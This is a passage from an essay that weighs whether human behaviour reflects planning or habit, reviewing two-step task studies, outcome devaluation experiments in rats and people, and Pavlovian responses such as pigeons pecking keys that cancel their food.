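If doing nothing is worth 0, the learner now stops. A slower learner, with α = 0.1 and a score that long training had brought close to 10, would need seven poisoned meals to bring its score below zero.

Psychologists call a test of this kind outcome devaluation, and whether rats pass it depends partly on how long they have trained.

### What each algorithm maximises

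Both algorithms pick the action with the highest number, so both maximise something. For the planner, that number is expected utility, though the planner can still choose badly if its model is wrong or it doesn't look far enough ahead.

The stored-value learner's score is a weighted average of past rewards and the starting score of 0. After three presses, the latest reward has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, the first an eighth, and the starting score the remaining eighth, so the score is seven eighths of 10. The learner stores a value for pressing the lever but no separate value for cheese, so its score would be the same if the lever had delivered 10 units' worth of warmth.

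If the surroundings stay the same for long enough, the stored scores come close to the rewards that the actions produce. Friedman's "as if" defence then works for both algorithms, until something changes and the learner hasn't yet experienced the change by acting. For example, a utility function that gives poisoned cheese a value of −10 predicts that both animals will leave the lever alone, but the animal that relies on stored scores still presses it.

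So the mechanism claim is false of a stored-value learner, even if the prediction claim holds for years in a stable environment. The latent-preference claim could still be true of a creature that uses both planning and stored values, as Muehlhauser suggested people do, so it matters how much people plan.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game in which planners and stored-value learners should behave differently. Seventeen adults played 201 rounds. Each round, a player chose between two arbitrary Tibetan characters. Each character led to one of two coloured screens 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent of the time. There, the player chose between two more options and either won money or got nothing.

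The chances of winning on the four final options drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so players had to keep learning. The researchers told them that each character usually led to one particular screen, but left them to find out which.

Suppose that character A usually leads to the pink screen and character B to the blue one. A woman picks A, lands on the blue screen by the rare route, and wins. If she relies on stored values, the win raises her score for A, so she is more likely to pick A again. If she plans, the win makes the blue screen look better, and B is the better way to get there. Say she now puts her chance of winning at 0.6 on blue and 0.5 on pink. Then

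chance of winning with A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

chance of winning with B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and she should switch to B. The two algorithms predict these effects on her next choice:

| Last round | Stored values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare route, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual route, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare route, no win | Switch | Repeat |

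The players showed some of both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a character after a win, whichever route had led to it, but the route also made a difference. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which a player scores each character by

w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

The median weight on planning (w) was 0.39, which left 0.61 for stored values. The middle half of the players had weights from 0.29 to 0.59. The model blends planned and stored values in every round, so the median doesn't mean that a typical player planned in 39 per cent of the rounds.

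If this analysis is right, the mechanism claim is at best partly true, even in a short game where people pay attention. But the result isn't evidence against the latent-preference claim, because both parts of the mixture use the same rewards. All the players may have wanted the money and pursued it in two ways at once.

A player could also produce the planning pattern without looking ahead when she chooses. Daw and colleagues mention algorithms that use a model to train stored values. When the woman wins on the blue screen, she might immediately realise that B is the usual way there and raise her score for B. In the next round, she would take the character with the higher score. The task is therefore good evidence that people use what they know about where actions lead, but weaker evidence that they forecast results when they choose.

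Drummond and Niv describe experiments by Ross Otto and colleagues in which people planned less when they were under stress or had to do a second task at the same time. Young children rely mostly on stored values in a version of the game with spaceships and aliens, and planning increases through adolescence.

### Whether the players understood the game

In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare recall that they set out to study habits with a two-step task and got results that neither planning nor stored values could explain. This led them to doubt that people mix the two. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for each event. Players travelled by magic carpet in one version and by spaceship in another.

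*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) reports that people who got the detailed instructions mostly planned, with little or no sign of using simple stored values. An early poster on the study (2018) gives the median weight on planning as 0.76 in the magic carpet version of the task and 0.79 in the spaceship version, about twice the 0.39 in the original experiment.

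They argue that someone who only plans can seem to use both algorithms if she plans with a wrong model. Suppose the woman who picked A and landed on blue thinks that the routes have changed, so that A now leads to blue. If she wins there, she will pick A again to get back to blue. If she loses, she will pick B to avoid it. Someone relying on stored values would make the same choices, but she made them by forecasting. If she makes this mistake only some of the time, her choices will look like a mixture of the two algorithms.

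Researchers can also mistake stored-value learning for planning. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare showed that with fairly small changes to the task, a simulated learner that uses only stored values can produce the pattern researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

The 2020 result may not be typical. Other researchers later gave the magic-carpet instructions to 59 people and still found a mixture of planning and stored values, even after excluding those who misunderstood the game. They also found some evidence that players relied more on stored values when each option always appeared in the same place on the screen, so that choosing it always took the same movement. We would expect this if part of the behaviour was habit.

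Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?* describes an experiment in which people spent three sessions on a two-step puzzle before one group received a full explanation of how it worked. Almost everyone in that group then planned, while most of the others kept using stored values. So people can plan in these tasks when they know the rules, but many don't when they have to discover the rules themselves. Everyday life is probably closer to the second case, since people rarely get a full explanation of a new boss or a new city.

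### Small neural networks fitted to individuals

People may also use a method that is neither of these algorithms nor a mixture of them. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) looked for other patterns by fitting very small neural networks to the choices of individual people and animals. Each unit in a network holds a number that, like a stored score, changes after every round. The researchers train the network to predict one individual's next choice, and it learns a rule for changing these numbers that they did not choose in advance. They then examine that rule.

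One person's 150 to 200 rounds are too few to train a network well. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small one for each person to match the large one's predictions.

Their data included 1,961 people who had played the original two-step game. Networks with only two to four units predicted people's choices better than any standard model that tracked the same number of changing quantities. The best networks had 5 to 20 units. These networks have many more adjustable numbers than the standard models, but the researchers tested them on choices they hadn't used for training. Networks fitted to simulated learners that followed a standard algorithm predicted no better than that algorithm did. So the advantage with real players probably comes from something the standard models miss, although in some cases it was small.

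One of the missing patterns appeared in several rats and mice on a simpler two-step task. A reward after the rare route made them nearly indifferent between the two actions. Stored values would have made them repeat the action they had just taken, and planning would have made them switch. In an equal mixture of the two, these effects would roughly cancel out and leave any earlier preference in place, but in these animals the earlier preference faded. In people, too, the effect of a reward depended on the route in a way the standard models didn't capture.

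The 39 per cent may therefore not measure how much a person plans. It may only be the best fit for a model that has to use these two components. But the networks don't show whether people forecast, because they describe how a choice depends on past events, not what the person was thinking.

### Deciding when to plan

If people do use both methods, a defender of the mechanism claim can answer that this is sensible, because planning takes time and effort, which a person who maximises utility should take into account too.

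Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an early version of this idea in 2005. In their theory, as Drummond and Niv explain it, the brain estimates an action's value in both ways and uses whichever estimate is more certain. Stored scores become more reliable each time the learner tries the action, while forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach because errors in the model add up.

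For example, the stored score for an action might be 8, give or take 1, while the forecast is 2, give or take 3. The brain could simply use the 8. Or it could average the two and give each a weight of one over the square of its margin of error:

(8 × 1 + 2 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 7.4

The theory explains why animals plan early in training and rely on habit later. It also fits an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When they were full, they pulled the chain much less but kept pressing the lever, perhaps because the lever press came earlier in the sequence and its results were harder to forecast. Similarly, chess players judge positions by experience in the middle of a game and calculate every line near the end.

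Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defended a more general version in 2020, which they call resource-rational analysis. They treat thinking as the use of a limited resource, and ask which way of thinking gives the best balance between good decisions and the cost of reaching them. On this view, a person should plan if

EU(choice after planning) − EU(choice from stored values) > cost of planning

The woman with the candle wastes 0.1 units of effort when she flicks the dead switch. If we score attention as well as light and effort, and stopping to think about the switch would lower her score by more than 0.1, then flicking it out of habit isn't a mistake.

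There is some evidence that people adjust how much they plan to how hard and how useful planning is. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) made planning harder while keeping the rewards for accuracy the same, and people relied more on habit. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn when planning is useful. In their task, two different opening screens led to the same pair of final states, whose rewards kept drifting. A player who relied on stored values would learn about each opening screen separately, while a planner could use what she had learned from one when she started from the other. Planning was therefore more useful to players whose opening screen changed often, and these players planned more in a later test.

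*Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025) gives a different kind of support, from neural networks trained on a task that people had also done. Networks without limits on memory and processing found the best strategy, which differed from what people did. The networks that behaved most like people had all the limits that the researchers had inferred from people's behaviour.

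Other findings fit less well. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that planning earned players little extra reward in the original two-step game. If planning also takes effort, players who weighed the two correctly should have relied almost entirely on stored values, but Daw and colleagues found substantial planning. The players may not have known how little planning helped. In a later experiment, clearer instructions led people to plan more accurately with less mental effort. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fall back on stored values because planning is more work, at least in this game.

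Even if people do choose sensibly between the two methods, the mechanism claim still fails. The defence that thinking takes effort explains why the brain would often do better not to forecast outcomes, but the woman still isn't forecasting when she reaches for the switch.

A defender of the model could say that the brain predicts whether planning will be worthwhile. But this prediction also takes effort, so the brain would need to decide whether to make it, and so on. At some point, the decision has to rest on something that takes less effort than a forecast. It could be a stored value for planning itself, which increases in situations where planning has been worthwhile before. The players in the experiment by Held and colleagues may have learned something like this.

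The defence can also become empty, because any failure to think looks rational if we assume that thinking takes enough effort, just as any choice maximises a utility function that we fit to it afterwards. Kool and colleagues avoided this by changing the difficulty themselves and predicting the result. We should also expect some habits to fail the test. Drummond and Niv mention people who have moved house and turn towards their old address while talking to a friend. A driver who does this may lose twenty minutes to save a second's thought. Her habit of not thinking about the route could still be worthwhile on average over a year of driving, but someone would have to check that.

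The defence is more useful to the latent-preference claim, because it suggests when we should expect people to act against their own preferences.

### One system or two

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, doubts that planning and stored values are fundamentally different. He imagines that every few hours your whole field of vision turns blue for a couple of seconds and then yellow. You would soon expect yellow after blue without knowing why. Byrnes thinks that people build their entire model of the world from simple learned associations like this one. Some stay isolated, while others become connected to everything else a person knows. In his view, "it feels good when I do X" is an isolated prediction of reward, and a plan is a prediction with more connections. Direct experience gives stronger predictions than a long chain of reasoning, so it motivates us more.

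He is probably right that there is no sharp line. Even a learner that relies on stored scores needs some model of the world, because it has to recognise that it is in the same situation and taking the same action as before. There are also algorithms in between. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) discusses one, the successor representation, which stores where each action eventually tends to lead and keeps the values of those places separately.

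Suppose a rat using this method has learned that the left door leads through a kitchen to cheese. Its memory links the door directly with cheese, so if it finds out elsewhere that the cheese is poisoned, it avoids the door immediately, as a planner would. But if someone puts it in the kitchen and it discovers that the kitchen now leads to an empty cellar, it will still go through the left door the next time it wants cheese. A planner would not, but this rat has not updated what it remembers about the door.

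So we may learn more by asking which kinds of news change a person's choice before she has tried the action again. The full mechanism claim requires all relevant news to have this effect. A continuum between the two algorithms makes the claim a matter of degree, but it still isn't true of acts at the stored-value end.

A critic of Byrnes argues nearly the opposite, that what looks like planning is mostly learned association. Byrnes gave the example of someone who orders a cake well in advance because he will enjoy eating it later. The critic replies that this person has picked up from other people the habit of ordering food when he thinks about food. Similarly, the critic says, many students apply to universities because people at their school do that at their age, not because they are comparing the lives they could lead. According to the critic, these patterns look goal-directed because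 people copy those who succeed, so useful patterns spread.

This is plausible for many large decisions, and easy to overlook, because people can usually give a reason for what they do. But it can't explain every decision. Nobody had taught the players in the two-step game what to do after reaching a blue screen by a rare route, yet many took the route into account. They were planning over two steps in a few seconds, though, while the critic's examples concern years. We could test whether the cake buyer plans by telling him that the bakery now delivers in a day. If he plans, he should see that he no longer needs to order so early.

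Even someone who plans all the time may not have a coherent utility function. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a planner whose desires come from past rewards. He pictures a demon that doesn't understand the world but can edit the planner's desires. When something is more rewarding than the planner expected, the demon makes whatever she was thinking about at the time more desirable. A child who eats sweets therefore comes to want them. If she later learns that sweets cause certain signals in her brain, she doesn't start to want the signals, because her desire for sweets already predicts the reward and the demon has nothing to correct. So a planner can learn from reward without having reward as her goal.

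Since the demon works by crude rules, the desires it produces may not be consistent. A person might find a plan attractive when she thinks about it one way and unattractive when she thinks about it another way, like the man who prefers the bank on some days and the school on others. If Byrnes is right, separating a person's planning from her habits would remove one source of inconsistency but might not reveal a single utility function.

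## Devaluation experiments: do people keep acting for outcomes they no longer want?

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson began publishing experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food and then learned, away from the lever, that the food made them sick. When the rats returned to the lever, those with moderate training pressed less, but those with much longer training kept pressing. If practice has the same effect on people, many of their most frequent actions don't depend on any forecast of the results.

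Researchers have been looking for this effect in people since at least 2009. Most haven't found it with Adams and Dickinson's test, although habits do appear in newer tests that make people respond quickly.

### Why the lever delivers nothing

This is outcome devaluation, the test from the poisoned cheese example. Experimenters put the rat off the food by letting it eat as much as it wants, or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). They do this away from the lever, so the rat can't learn by pressing it that the food is now unpleasant.

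During the test, the lever delivers no food. If it did, a rat that pressed out of habit could learn from the unwanted pellets to stop, and after a few presses it would look like a planner. Without food, the rat can only work out that pressing is pointless by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing, so researchers compare how often rats press for the devalued food and for a food they still want. A rat that plans should press less for the devalued food, while a rat acting from habit should press equally for both. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the difference is often largest at the start of the test, so a researcher who counts presses for longer is more likely to conclude that the rats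 are acting from habit.

They also warn that the evidence for habit in this test is the lack of a difference in how much a rat presses for each food. A rat might press equally for both because it is confused or hasn't yet learned what the lever does. An experiment with too few rats can also miss a real difference.

A related test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as attractive as before but changes whether the action produces it. The woman who flicks a light switch in a power cut is a natural example, since she still wants light but the switch no longer provides it. If the power were on but she had a migraine that made light painful, this would be outcome devaluation instead. If she still flicked the switch on her way into the bathroom, she would be acting for an outcome she didn't want.

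### When rats form habits

Other researchers have repeated Adams's result many times, but mostly under narrow conditions. Watson and colleagues explain that rats form habits faster when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods usually keep responding to changes in the foods' value, even after long training.

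Some recent results don't fit a simple change from planning to habit. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less for the devalued food. The 16-day result fits the usual account, but the 2-day group had hardly had time to form a habit. Watson and colleagues warn about this kind of result, where a rat fails the test for a reason other than habit.

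Long training doesn't always produce habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats learned to press a lever for alcohol. Even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed less on average if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar water. With more training, some rats became less sensitive to what they had just drunk, while others became more sensitive.

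By contrast, habits can form quickly when a clear signal prompts the action. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes an experiment on 13 rats in which each trial began with a lever sliding into the cage. After one session, the rats responded less for an outcome once it was devalued, but with further training they quickly became insensitive to devaluation.

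An animal can also perform one action out of habit but not another. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* reports that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward but licked less and checked less often whether the reward had arrived. Calling these mice either planners or habitual would therefore be misleading.

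### Chocolates and corn chips

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty published the first demonstration in people in 2009. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw abstract pictures that showed which key to press. One key earned M&Ms and the other earned Fritos, a brand of corn chip. A reward became available about every ten seconds, however fast they pressed. Sixteen people trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and 15 trained for twelve sessions over three days. The researchers then asked each person to eat one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and tested them for three minutes without rewards.

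The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues give the effect size as 0.78, large enough that a study with eight people per group should have had an 80 per cent chance of finding it again.

Five experiments between 2011 and 2016 tested whether people keep acting for outcomes they no longer want, with at least 24 people in nearly every group. In the first two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock to either wrist or a loud noise in either ear. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earphone.

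The third experiment was a slips-of-action task. Participants learned which of two keys to press for each of four pictures, and each picture earned a different kind of coin. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash, after which two of the coins lost participants points instead of earning them. Each picture appeared for one second, and participants had to press only for coins that still earned points. Pressing for either of the other coins counted as a slip of action. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's study outside the scanner, in New York and Amsterdam.

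The last column of this table gives the strength of the evidence on whether longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. For example, "4.0 to 1 against" means that the data were four times as probable if longer training made no difference as if it did.

| Task | People | Shortest and longest training | Evidence for an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shocks | 74 | 2 and 33 trials per signal | 1.8 to 1 against |
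| Avoid noises | 72 | 4 and 96 trials per signal | 1.4 to 1 for |
| Earn coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per picture | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | 1 and 3 days | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 and 3 days | 3.7 to 1 against |

The noise experiment is the only exception, and its results don't show a habit growing with practice. Compared with people trained on 4 trials per signal, people trained on 48 seemed somewhat less sensitive, but people trained on 96 were no less sensitive. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses to the disconnected side by 74 percentage points on average, and their responses to the other side by 2.

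In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times in training, compared with 1,900 for the one-day group. In the test, both groups pressed faster than before for the snack they still wanted and more slowly for the one they no longer wanted. The difference between these changes was 0.84 presses a second in the three-day group and 0.66 in the one-day group, so more practice didn't make people less sensitive to whether they still wanted the snack.

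De Wit and colleagues noticed a difference in the instructions that might explain the original result. Tricomi's participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more snacks, while participants in New York and Amsterdam heard this every day. Tricomi's one-day group took the test on that first day and the three-day group took it two days later, so the one-day group may have been better at stopping because they had just heard that they could.

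### Larger studies

To settle the disagreement, four laboratories agreed to repeat Tricomi's experiment and to publish their predictions and methods in advance. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 306 people in five samples, who trained for one day or three. Longer training had no significant effect in any sample. In all five, people cut back more on the snack they had just eaten.

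Pool and colleagues also combined their data with the earlier studies, including Tricomi's. On average, devaluation changed people's pressing by 0.54 standard deviations after short training and by 0.41 after long training. The difference is in the direction habit theory predicts, but it is small and could easily be due to chance.

Pool and colleagues then looked for an explanation in questionnaires that 199 participants had filled in. Among people with little anxiety, worry or discontent, longer training did make pressing less sensitive to devaluation. People who scored high on these traits were insensitive to devaluation even after one day of training, and longer training made no clear difference. The team suggests this could explain why Tricomi found an effect, because anxious people are less likely to volunteer for a brain-scanning study.

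This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't predicted the result, and the result hasn't replicated well. Gera and colleagues, in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels* (2022), ran the same task in a brain scanner, with 62 people training for three days and 61 for one. They found no effect of training, and their data didn't support the link with stress either.

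Other kinds of training have had similar results. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019), neither five times as much training nor a distracting task made people more likely to respond from habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes three experiments in which people practised one response four times as often as another for three days. The experimenters then made pressing prevent a reward instead of earning it. People were no more likely to persist with the response they had practised more than with the other one.

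*Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports five pilot experiments that moved the training out of the laboratory. In total, 177 people had either short or extended training on a button-pressing game on their phones. Those with extended training got better at playing while doing something else, which suggests that their pressing had become more automatic. But there was no good evidence that it had become less sensitive to devaluation.

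*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* is at least one report of success, using a task designed to produce habits through longer training. It argues that laboratory experiments usually fail because they give people too little practice, over too few sessions, in a setting unlike everyday life. This could be right, but the smartphone study tried to solve the same problem and failed.

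### Why extra practice made so little difference

These failures could mean that people plan more than rats do. All the participants in the shock and noise experiments could say which pedal prevented which outcome. People can use that knowledge as soon as someone tells them that an electrode is disconnected.

But the comparison with rats isn't fair, because nearly all the human experiments trained people on two actions with two outcomes. Rats trained this way usually remain sensitive to devaluation too. To find out whether people plan more than rats, researchers would have to train both on a single action for a single reward, and for a similar fraction of their lives.

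The laboratory may also encourage people to plan. A participant does one simple task and has little else to think about. Just before the test, an experimenter removes an electrode from her wrist or gives her a large bowl of popcorn, so she can tell that something has changed. Watson and colleagues note that even in rats, a noticeable change between training and test can bring planning back. Three days of training is also short compared with the average of 66 days that people took to form a new habit in one diary study.

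I think the best explanation is that outcome devaluation measures how well people plan and is a poor measure of how strong their habits are. People can pass the test despite a strong habit if they notice the urge to press and resist it, and they can fail without any habit if they plan badly.

De Wit and colleagues give the example of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who make more slips of action than other people. These slips may come from weak planning rather than stronger habits, because the patients who slipped most were those who knew least about which action led to which outcome.

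On this view, practice could make an action more automatic without making it harder to stop. The results from the smartphone players and the Amsterdam participants fit this. The Amsterdam participants who had trained for three days were more likely to say they pressed without having to remember to, but they were just as good at stopping as the other group. In a second, faster test, participants in both groups saw each picture 27 times and pressed on average about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

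### People who kept pressing

Averages can hide people who didn't change at all. Pool and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity to devaluation as

(V after − V before) − (D after − D before)

where V is how fast she presses for the snack she still wants and D is how fast she presses for the devalued one. If she pressed for both twice a second in training, and in the test presses twice a second for the first and once every two seconds for the other, she scores 1.5. Someone acting purely from habit should score about zero.

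The scores fell into two clusters. The 94 people in the first clearly changed their behaviour, while the 212 in the second changed it little or not at all. The second cluster included 68 per cent of those who trained for one day and 71 per cent of those who trained for three. Pool and colleagues suggest that most people form habits on this task within a day, so further training would add little.

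If so, about two thirds of the participants were acting without regard to what they wanted, after less than twenty minutes of practice. *Habits Need Time*, a 2025 preprint, argues instead that the test was flawed, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) develop the argument in *The evaluation of devaluation*. A woman who is full of popcorn knows that nobody will make her eat what she wins. She may keep pressing because she would like some popcorn later, because she wants to do well in the experiment, or because pressing is less boring than sitting still. She would then be planning for an outcome that the experimenters hadn't devalued.

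To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both worth money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that one of the two would now reduce their winnings. Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed it a little. Longer training still didn't produce more habits. In the three-day group, 77 per cent clearly changed their behaviour, compared with 56 per cent in the one-day group. This is hard to explain if a day of practice is enough to form a strong habit.

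They also found that people who still liked the devalued outcome changed their behaviour less, in their own experiment and in the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments. The correlations were only 0.32, 0.20 and 0.28, so a failure to put people off the snack explains some of the persistent pressing but perhaps not most of it. The comparison between money and snacks isn't conclusive either, because a clear warning that gold now costs money may make people think harder.

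The scoring can also be misleading. Someone who presses for each reward only once every five seconds in training, and then stops pressing for the devalued one altogether, scores just 0.2. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people like this in their data, who never pressed for the devalued outcome but ended up in the "insensitive" cluster.

De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Kicking the habit* that a test can show behaviour is habitual only if it targets the outcomes that might control it. They reused the design of some earlier experiments but tested other outcomes, and found that participants knew about outcomes that could explain their apparently habitual behaviour.

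This is the same difficulty as with the light switch, which the woman might flick because she likes the click. De Houwer and colleagues named the other outcome and tested it, as a defender of the planning model ought to do. To test whether participants press because they are bored, we could give them a magazine and see whether they stop.

### Habits that last half a second

If people have habits but override them, the habits should show when people don't have time to do so. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols, and practised either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols and controlled how long participants had to prepare each response.

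People who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than people who had practised once, but only when the time to respond was less than about 600 milliseconds. The people with more practice knew the new rule as well as the others, but their old response was ready first.

Researchers have also found signs of habit even in correct responses. David Luque and colleagues reported in 2020 that people were slower to respond correctly after an outcome lost its value, and that this delay grew with training, though only under time pressure. The delay suggests that people first had to suppress the old response.

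In *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (2025), Oh and Collins looked for habits without rushing people. Students moved a figure through a maze by pressing keys. They practised with an orange figure for 200 or 600 trials, then learned the rules for a blue figure, which swapped the correct keys in two of the maze's arms. In the final test, the two figures alternated at random. The colour was visible only at the start of each trial, so students had to remember it while they chose their next moves.

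Oh and Collins counted a slip whenever a student pressed the key that was correct for the other colour. Their habit index is

(S blue − R blue / 2) − (S orange − R orange / 2)

where S is the share of slips and R is the share of other errors, which they used to estimate how many slips were just random mistakes. A high score means that students slipped towards the well-practised orange rules more than towards the blue ones. Between half a second and one second after the choice appeared, the index was 0.17 higher in the group with 600 trials than in the group with 200. After two and a half seconds, the difference was only 0.02 and could have been due to chance.

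This supports the idea that habits appear early and planning then corrects them, but the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 70 of 143 students for reasons such as not learning the second set of rules or pressing keys at random. Extra practice most clearly reduced slips with the orange figure. Students made somewhat more slips with the blue figure, which we would normally call acting from habit, but this increase wasn't significant by itself.

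The quick tests also differ from the snack test in what people have to do. In the snack test, they only have to stop pressing, while in Hardwick's task they have to press a different key. Yue Du and Adrian Haith reported in 2025 that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more easily than starting it. If so, a person might automatically prepare the wrong movement but still find it easy not to make it.

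### Habits and stored values

De Wit and colleagues cite several studies that compared devaluation tests with the two-step task. People who planned more in the two-step task were better at responding to devaluation, but how much they relied on stored values made no difference. So the weight of 0.61 that the median player gave to stored values in that task doesn't measure how much of a person's behaviour is habit, in the sense of a response made regardless of its outcome.

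One possible reason is that habits depend on repetition, not reward. A stored value rises when an action is rewarded, but a habit might get stronger each time a person performs the action, even without a reward. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying how often people made a choice separately from how much reward it earned. People who had made a choice more often in training showed a stronger habit in the later test, and the researchers conclude that habits may form without external reward.

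They also gave the same people several established tests of habit, including outcome devaluation, contingency degradation and a two-step task. They found no evidence that the tests measured the same thing, or that any test was related to how habitual people said they were in everyday life. So a person who makes many slips in one of these tasks may be no more likely than others to flick a dead light switch.

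### How much behaviour could still be unplanned

In human devaluation experiments, people who know that an outcome has lost its value and have a few seconds to respond usually act for it less, even after pressing for it thousands of times. These experiments therefore don't support the claim that most behaviour is unplanned.

But passing the test doesn't prove that a person plans every action. Someone who hears that gold now costs money could adopt the rule "don't press for gold" and follow it without forecasting anything. The successor representation would also pass, as it did with the poisoned cheese. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people respond to the value of outcomes than that they forecast the results of each act.

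The quick tests show that people can make practised responses that don't depend on what they currently want, at least for about half a second. That is long enough to flick a switch or reach for the wrong gear, but it doesn't explain how someone could drive all the way to her old house. She has plenty of time to correct herself and doesn't, presumably because she is thinking about something else.

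Watson and colleagues describe a theory that could explain this. A decision starts a familiar sequence of actions, which then runs without the person checking where each step leads. For example, someone who decides to stop at the dry cleaner on the way to work may drive straight past it. If this is right, we can't simply divide behaviour into planned and unplanned acts, because the same drive begins with a plan and continues as a habit.

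The quick tests give more support to the latent-preference claim. Hardwick's participants pressed the right key when they had more time, so we can say what they would have done without the error. But the experimenters had told them which answers were right. Nobody sets a right answer for a woman who keeps pressing for popcorn when she is full, and we would have to find out whether she wants some for later before calling her presses a mistake.

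## Experiments on reactions that ignore their consequences

Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertisements, taught a raccoon to drop a coin into a box for food. When they gave it two coins, it wouldn't let go of them and rubbed them together for minutes at a time, much as raccoons handle their food. It did this more and more, although the rubbing only delayed its meals. *Animal emotion*, a review, notes that similar feeding behaviour disrupted the Brelands' training in a range of species.

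The rubbing was a Pavlovian response, a built-in reaction to a stimulus or to a cue that predicts it. An animal reacts this way whether or not it benefits. The raccoon had learned that coins go with food, so it handled them like food. The woman who flicks a dead light switch does so out of habit, because flicking it used to give her light. A Pavlovian response, by contrast, may never have been useful, and it can continue even when it makes the animal miss a meal every time.

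### Pigeons whose pecks cancelled their food

Pigeons will peck a light that predicts food. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit up a key on the wall and then delivered grain, whatever the bird did. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once in 160 trials.

The birds might have learned this by accident, if some of them happened to peck just before the grain arrived. To rule this out, David and Harriet Williams changed the experiment in 1969 so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. A bird that planned, or that learned only from the consequences of its pecks, should have stopped pecking. But *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) recounts that most of the birds went on pecking, though less than before, and lost a lot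 of food. Only one collected more than 90 per cent of the grain.

Schwartz, in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, tested whether the birds pecked because they found it rewarding to turn off the light. When the light stayed on after a peck, pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never got food by approaching it. They still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but not when the key signalled sand.

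Lesaint and colleagues offer an explanation of why the pecking doesn't die out. In their model, a light becomes more attractive each time food follows it and less attractive each time food fails to come. Suppose the light's attraction is 6, food is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the bird pecks whenever the attraction is above 5. Then

peck, no food: 6 + 0.5 × (0 − 6) = 3

no peck, food: 3 + 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 6.5

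peck, no food: 6.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 6.5) = 3.25

and so on. Whenever the bird stops pecking, the food comes back and makes the light attractive again, so it loses half its meals for as long as the experiment lasts.

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key that cancelled food when pecked with a white key that didn't. The pigeons were sensitive to this difference in consequences but kept pecking the red key. When Williams and Williams added a second key on which pecks had no effect, the birds mostly pecked that one, and they switched when the experimenters swapped the keys. Lesaint and colleagues' model reproduces this too, because food always follows the harmless key but follows the other only when the bird doesn't peck it.

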